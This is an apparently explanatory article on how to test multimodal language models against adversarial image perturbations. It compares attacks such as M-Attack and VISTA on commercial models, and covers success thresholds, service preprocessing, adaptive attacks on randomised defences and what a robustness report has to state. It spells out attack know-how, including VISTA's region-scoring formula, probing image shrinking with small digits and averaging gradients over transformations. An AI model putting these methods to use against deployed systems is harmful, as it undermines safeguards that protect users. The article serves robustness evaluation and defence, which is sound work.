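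One altered image that fools a model shows a weakness, but a model is robust only if every perturbation within the budget fails, and there are far too many to try. With a budget of 16/255, each of a small image's 150,528 pixel values can take up to 33 settings, so the number of possible perturbations has more than 228,000 digits. An attack adjusts one perturbation over perhaps 300 steps, guided by surrogates that may differ from the target.

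The measured success rate is at best a lower limit on the share of images that some attacker could alter to make the model fail. Counting an image as vulnerable if any attack succeeds on it can raise this limit. If one attack succeeds on images 1 to 30 out of 100 and another on images 21 to 50, at least half the images are vulnerable, although each attack succeeds only 30% of the time. The clean images need as many tries as the attacked ones, because a model whose answers vary will sometimes give a wrong one without any attack.

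### Checking that the attack works

When Li, Xu and colleagues attacked GPT-4o, AnyAttack reached a targeted success rate of 0.8% and MPCAttack reached 78.4%. A tester who used only AnyAttack would have wrongly thought GPT-4o almost immune. A low success rate is not evidence that a model is robust if the attack fails on every model, and AnyAttack stayed at or below 1.3% on all eight models in the study, including open ones that other attacks fooled most of the time.

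Testers can check the attack by sending the same files to an open model known to be vulnerable. Including a model that uses one of the surrogates' encoders also helps. If the altered images don't even shift that encoder's features, the code probably has a mistake, such as a wrong image size.

Passing this check is necessary but not enough to show that a model is robust. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) ran M-Attack on three commercial models. It succeeded on 96% of images with GPT-5 and 81% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only 9% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because the attack clearly worked on the other two models, Claude looked robust. But their own attack, VISTA, then reached 64% on Claude without querying it beforehand.

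Low success rates across several attacks can also be misleading. At a budget of 8/255, M-Attack, FOA-Attack and VISTA each succeeded on at most 5% of images against Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Nie and colleagues tested the same model at the same budget, O-Attack succeeded on 40%, even under a stricter success threshold. The two studies used different samples of images, so the exact gap is uncertain, but an attacker could evidently exceed 5%.

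### What queries add

A transfer-only test might also underestimate a weakness because it uses no information from the target to build the attack. VISTA allows a fairly direct comparison because its two versions differ in which model they query.

VISTA covers part of the original image with a grey square, 32 pixels on each side, and gives the result to a multimodal model with three prompts. One asks for a neutral description, one asks whether the target content is present, and one suggests that it is. The answers give each region a score

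u = 0.40 D + 0.25 C + 0.20 I + 0.15 S

where D is how much the neutral description changes when the square covers the region, C is how far the model accepts the target content when asked about it, I is how far it accepts the suggestion, and S is how far the neutral description moves from the original content towards the target. Forty covered versions with three prompts each, plus one description of the clean image, make 121 queries.

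The scores form a map of the image. The attack can use the full perturbation budget in high-scoring regions and less elsewhere. It also gives more weight to surrogates whose attention matches the map. The gradients come from eight open encoders, so the questioned model only guides the search.

VISTA-Proxy puts the 121 queries to Qwen3-VL, an open model on the attacker's own machine. VISTA-Victim puts them to the target. The targeted success rates on 100 image pairs, in per cent, were:

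| Attack | Queries to the target per image | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM with queries | 800 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| M-Attack | 0 | 96 | 81 | 9 |
| FOA-Attack | 0 | 92 | 84 | 20 |
| VISTA-Proxy | 0 | 93 | 81 | 64 |
| VISTA-Victim | 121 | 97 | 85 | 70 |

Questioning the target instead of Qwen3-VL raised the success rate by only four to six points, which could be chance with 100 images. Removing the map made a much larger difference on Claude, lowering VISTA-Victim's success rate from 70% to 19%. So M-Attack's 9% success rate came mostly from a weakness in the attack, and a better transfer-only attack could fix most of that weakness.

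It is less clear why the map helps. The success rate on Claude was 58% when only the map's control over where the perturbation goes was removed, and 56% when only its control over the surrogates was removed. Extra computing time is not the main reason. VISTA-Proxy normally spends about six minutes per image on optimisation, compared with three for FOA-Attack, but stopping it after two minutes still gave a 52% success rate on Claude. These times exclude the questioning.

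Query-based attacks can also have very low success rates. AttackVLM's queries clearly helped against MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA in 2023, but against the three commercial models, its success rate never exceeded 3%, even with 800 queries per image. A failed query-based test therefore needs the same checks as a failed transfer test.

Studies often rule out queries for reasons that don't apply to an evaluator. In the MABA study, Li and colleagues avoid querying the target to stay stealthy, but a tester working with the developer's permission doesn't need stealth. Cost is rarely an obstacle either, since VISTA-Victim's queries cost between 15 and 21 US cents per image. A tester who can afford both transfer and query attacks should report their results separately, because the two kinds of attack assume different access to the model.

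### Goal, threshold and prompt

A low targeted success rate may only mean that the attacker failed to control the answer. MPCAttack, for example, succeeded against Claude 3.5 in 8.2% of targeted tests but 66.7% of untargeted ones. This is easy to check, because the tester can compare the answers already collected with the original image as well as the target.

The success threshold can also exclude real successes. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared their judge model with three people, who read 300 answers to VISTA-Proxy's images without knowing the judge's verdicts. With a threshold of 0.3, the judge agreed with the majority of the three on 93.7% of the answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the people counted 62 successes out of 100 and the judge counted 64.

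For VISTA-Victim, raising the threshold from 0.3 to the more usual 0.5 lowered the success rate on Claude from 70% to 31%. A threshold of 0.5 would probably have missed about half of the answers that people accept as successes. A threshold of 0.3 isn't necessarily right elsewhere, since a judge with different instructions may give higher or lower scores. When a rate is surprisingly low, the answers just below the threshold are worth reading.

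The wording of the prompt seems to matter less, at least for descriptions. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy sent the same altered images with four different requests for a description, and the attack's success rate on each model varied by no more than three points.

### Answers that change without an attack

Unstable answers inflate an untargeted rate, which can make a robust model look weak and an attack that hardly works look effective. AnyAttack had an untargeted rate of 42.2% on Claude 3.5 and between 7.6% and 13.4% on the other three closed models, but its targeted rate on Claude 3.5 was 0.4%.

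The results for Chain of Attack help to interpret this. The untargeted rates, in per cent, were:

| Target model | Chain of Attack | AnyAttack | MPCAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 36.1 | 42.2 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.9 | 37.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 99.2 |

On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, AnyAttack did much more damage than Chain of Attack, so a good part of AnyAttack's 37.8% must come from the perturbation. On Claude 3.5, the two weak attacks gave similar rates, which fits both earlier explanations for Chain of Attack's high rate: varying descriptions, or sensitivity to any noise.

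Repeated clean descriptions and random noise can separate the two. The results might look like this, with invented untargeted rates in per cent:

| Clean image described again | Random noise | Attack | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41 | 44 | The model's descriptions vary by themselves |
| 5 | 40 | 44 | Any noise of this size disturbs the model |
| 5 | 7 | 44 | The attack works |

The tester can then estimate the attack's own effect. If a share u of the images would count as successes without it, the attack's success rate on the remaining images is

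(observed rate − u) / (1 − u)

For MPCAttack on Claude 3.5, u is probably no higher than Chain of Attack's 36.1%, because asking again about a clean image should not change the answer more often than a weak attack does. The attack effect is 48% if u is 36.1% and 66.7% if u is 0. The true effect is probably between these values, so the model is still far from robust.

### Resizing and compression by the service

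A service may shrink or compress an image before the model receives it. Suppose an attack raises one pixel value by 16 and lowers its neighbour by 16. If the service halves the image by averaging neighbours, the two changes cancel out, but they would survive if the attack had raised both values by 16. An attacker who knows about the shrinking can therefore use coarser patterns.

One way to detect shrinking is to send random digits in small print. If the model reads digits ten pixels high on a canvas 500 pixels wide, but not on one 4,000 pixels wide, the service probably shrinks large images. The tester can then send three versions of the attack:

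- the altered images as computed
- enlarged copies, in which each pixel becomes a block of identical pixels, so that shrinking restores roughly the original file
- images from an attack that shrinks and compresses the picture by random amounts at every step

If either of the last two versions succeeds much more often, preprocessing was hiding a weakness. The tester can check this again by shrinking images the same way for an open model, where the tester controls every step. The enlarged copies help only if the service shrinks them, so they must be larger than the limit found using the digits.

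Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tried several operations on finished VISTA images, using 50 pictures. The targeted success rates, in per cent, were:

| Operation | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 94 |
| JPEG compression, quality 90 | 90 | 96 |
| JPEG compression, quality 80 | 94 | 90 |
| JPEG compression, quality 70 | 92 | 92 |
| Resizing to 512 pixels | 92 | 96 |
| Resizing to 768 pixels | 90 | 94 |
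| Added Gaussian noise | 68 | 68 |
| Median filter | 78 | 64 |
| Averaging neighbouring pixels | 62 | 56 |

Ordinary JPEG compression is therefore unlikely to explain a very low success rate, at least with an attack like VISTA. The resizing results are less informative because they come from enlarging VISTA's 224-pixel-wide images to 512 or 768 pixels, whereas a service is more likely to shrink a large photograph. Of these operations, averaging is the most similar to shrinking, and it reduced success the most.

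They also uploaded 100 VISTA-Proxy images by hand to the three services' websites, where 92% succeeded, compared with an average of 79% in the main test. They don't explain the difference or say how they chose the images, and one of their website examples is labelled GPT-5.5 instead of GPT-5. The upload test shows that the attack can work through a website, but not that websites are more vulnerable than other ways of reaching the models.

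### Defences, and whether the attacker knew about them

A low success rate may come from a defence, such as a filter on incoming images or an encoder trained on perturbed ones. Whether the defence holds depends on what the attacker knows when computing the adversarial images.

Suppose a service shifts every picture slightly to the left or right at random. Perturbation A raises the similarity to the target by 0.4 without a shift and by 0.1 after a left shift, but lowers it by 0.1 after a right shift. Perturbation B raises the similarity by 0.2 in every case. An attacker who doesn't know about the shifts will choose A and achieve nothing on average, while one who knows will choose B. A test that uses only A will therefore make the defence look perfect, even though B still raises the similarity by 0.2.

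An attack that takes the defence into account is called adaptive. For random transformations, it looks for the δ that maximises

average over T of cos( f(T(x + δ)), f(t) )

where T is a transformation drawn at random, f the surrogate's encoder, x the original image and t the target image. In practice, the attacker averages the gradient over several random transformations at each step.

Malik and colleagues found that randomly transforming images raised ordinary models' performance under attack from near zero to about the level of models with specially trained encoders, with little loss on clean images. Their attacker had the model's architecture, weights and gradients but did not know about the transformations. An attacker who did know might adapt and recover much of the lost success, so the gain is best read as an upper limit.

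The VISTA filter results have the same limitation, because the filters acted on finished images. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also don't report how well the models described clean images after filtering. A filter that made every picture unrecognisable would bring the targeted success rate close to zero, so a tester should run the clean images through the same filter and report both scores.

The evidence for adversarially trained encoders (those trained on perturbed images) is stronger. Malik and colleagues attacked models built around such encoders, mostly with access to the weights, so they could take gradients through the defence itself. The large gains over earlier robust encoders therefore did not depend on the attacker being unaware of the defence.

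The choice of robust encoder matters. Malik and colleagues trained a single matrix to map each encoder's features onto CLIP's, then tested how well the mapped features classified perturbed images. Very large encoders trained on perturbed images paired with text did well, while smaller encoders adversarially trained only on ImageNet did much worse. This test lets developers reject a poor candidate without the expense of training a whole multimodal model. The robust models also produced much less toxic text when an attacker combined an altered image with a harmful prompt, even though they had not been trained against such attacks.

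A tester can't see whether a closed service uses a robust encoder. If it does, images computed on ordinary CLIP surrogates may fail because the surrogates differ from the target's encoder. Adding a robust encoder such as FARE to the surrogates is a sensible precaution, since Mei and colleagues found that images computed on FARE transferred much better even to ordinary models.

Longer reasoning did not work as a defence in the VISTA tests. VISTA-Proxy succeeded on 60% of images when Claude Sonnet 4.6 used extended thinking, compared with 64% in the main test.

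### How results age

A low rate describes one version of a model, and the next version may behave quite differently. Li, Xu and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude 3.5, and Nie and colleagues later tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The targeted success rates, in per cent, were:

| Attack | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 67.6 | 29.1 | 3.5 | 42.8 |
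| FOA-Attack | 69.3 | 35.0 | 7.3 | 50.2 |
| MPCAttack | 88.0 | 43.5 | 8.2 | 76.7 |

All three attacks succeeded less often on the newer GPT model and more often on the newer Claude model. The two studies used different image sets, but a test that was harder or easier overall would have moved both companies' results in the same direction. This gives some reason to think the models themselves changed.

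The size of the change is much less certain, because studies also report different rates for the same model. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, M-Attack succeeded 42.8% of the time in Nie and colleagues' test but only 9% in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's, even though their lower threshold should have raised the rate. On GPT-5, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 96%, and Li, Xu and colleagues 67.6%. These gaps of 28 to 34 points are not much smaller than the differences of about 39 points in M-Attack's rate between versions. Image size, the choice of pictures and how the model was accessed could all contribute.

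To compare versions, a tester should send the same saved files to both in the same week, while the old version is still available. The files should come from a transfer-only attack, because images made using queries to the old version give the new one an unfair advantage. Whenever the test is repeated, it helps to also send the files to an open model with fixed weights. If that model's score changes, something in the test has changed, perhaps the judge model. Scoring the old answers again with the current judge would show whether the judge is the cause.

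Testing a new model with only saved attack images can still underestimate its risk, because attacks also improve. In the VISTA study, a tester who used only M-Attack images would have measured a 9% success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and missed the 64% reached by a newer attack. A repeat test should include both the saved images and a current attack.

Nie and colleagues warn against treating results from one model version as measurements of another in the same family. Short names make this mistake easy. In their paper, "Claude 4.6" means Claude Sonnet 4.6, and "Gemini 3.1" means a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model. Their main results include Grok 4.3, but the only Grok model in their list of exact identifiers is Grok 4.1 Fast.

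The newest models they tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Neither their study nor the VISTA study includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, and results for older models can't replace testing them.

### What a report has to state

Nie and colleagues list what someone would need to repeat their evaluation: the image pairs, captions, random seeds, model versions, settings and raw answers. They add that even a fixed prompt and model name don't guarantee the same output, because the company may update the service. A claim of robustness needs further details, so that readers can rule out the other explanations for a low rate:

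| Fact to state | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| Exact model identifier, test dates, and whether access was through a website or a programming interface | Which version and service the result describes |
| Image pairs, image size and file format | Whether the pictures were unusual, or the service may have shrunk them |
| Surrogate checkpoints and any relation to the target | Whether the attack had to transfer to an unfamiliar encoder |
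| Attack, budget, steps, time per image and random seeds | Whether the attack had a fair chance |
| Number of queries to the target while computing each image | Whether this was a transfer-only test |
| Goal, threshold, prompts, model settings and judge model | What counts as a success |
| Success rate of the same files on a vulnerable open model | Whether the attack works at all |
| Results for repeated clean images and for random noise | How many answers change without an attack |
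| Number of refusals and how they count | Whether filters lowered the rate |
| Known defences, and whether the attack was adaptive | Whether a defence depends on surprise |
| Clean score, with and without any added defence | What the protection costs |
| Number of images and confidence intervals | Whether a difference could be chance |
| Each raw answer with its score | Whether another judge or threshold changes the result |

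With these facts, a tester can replace "the model is robust" with a claim that others can check. Such a claim, with invented figures, might read: "On 5 and 6 October 2026, three transfer attacks with a budget of 16/255 and no queries made the model describe the target image in at most 4% of 1,000 pairs. The rate was 1% for random noise and at least 70% on an open model that received the same files."
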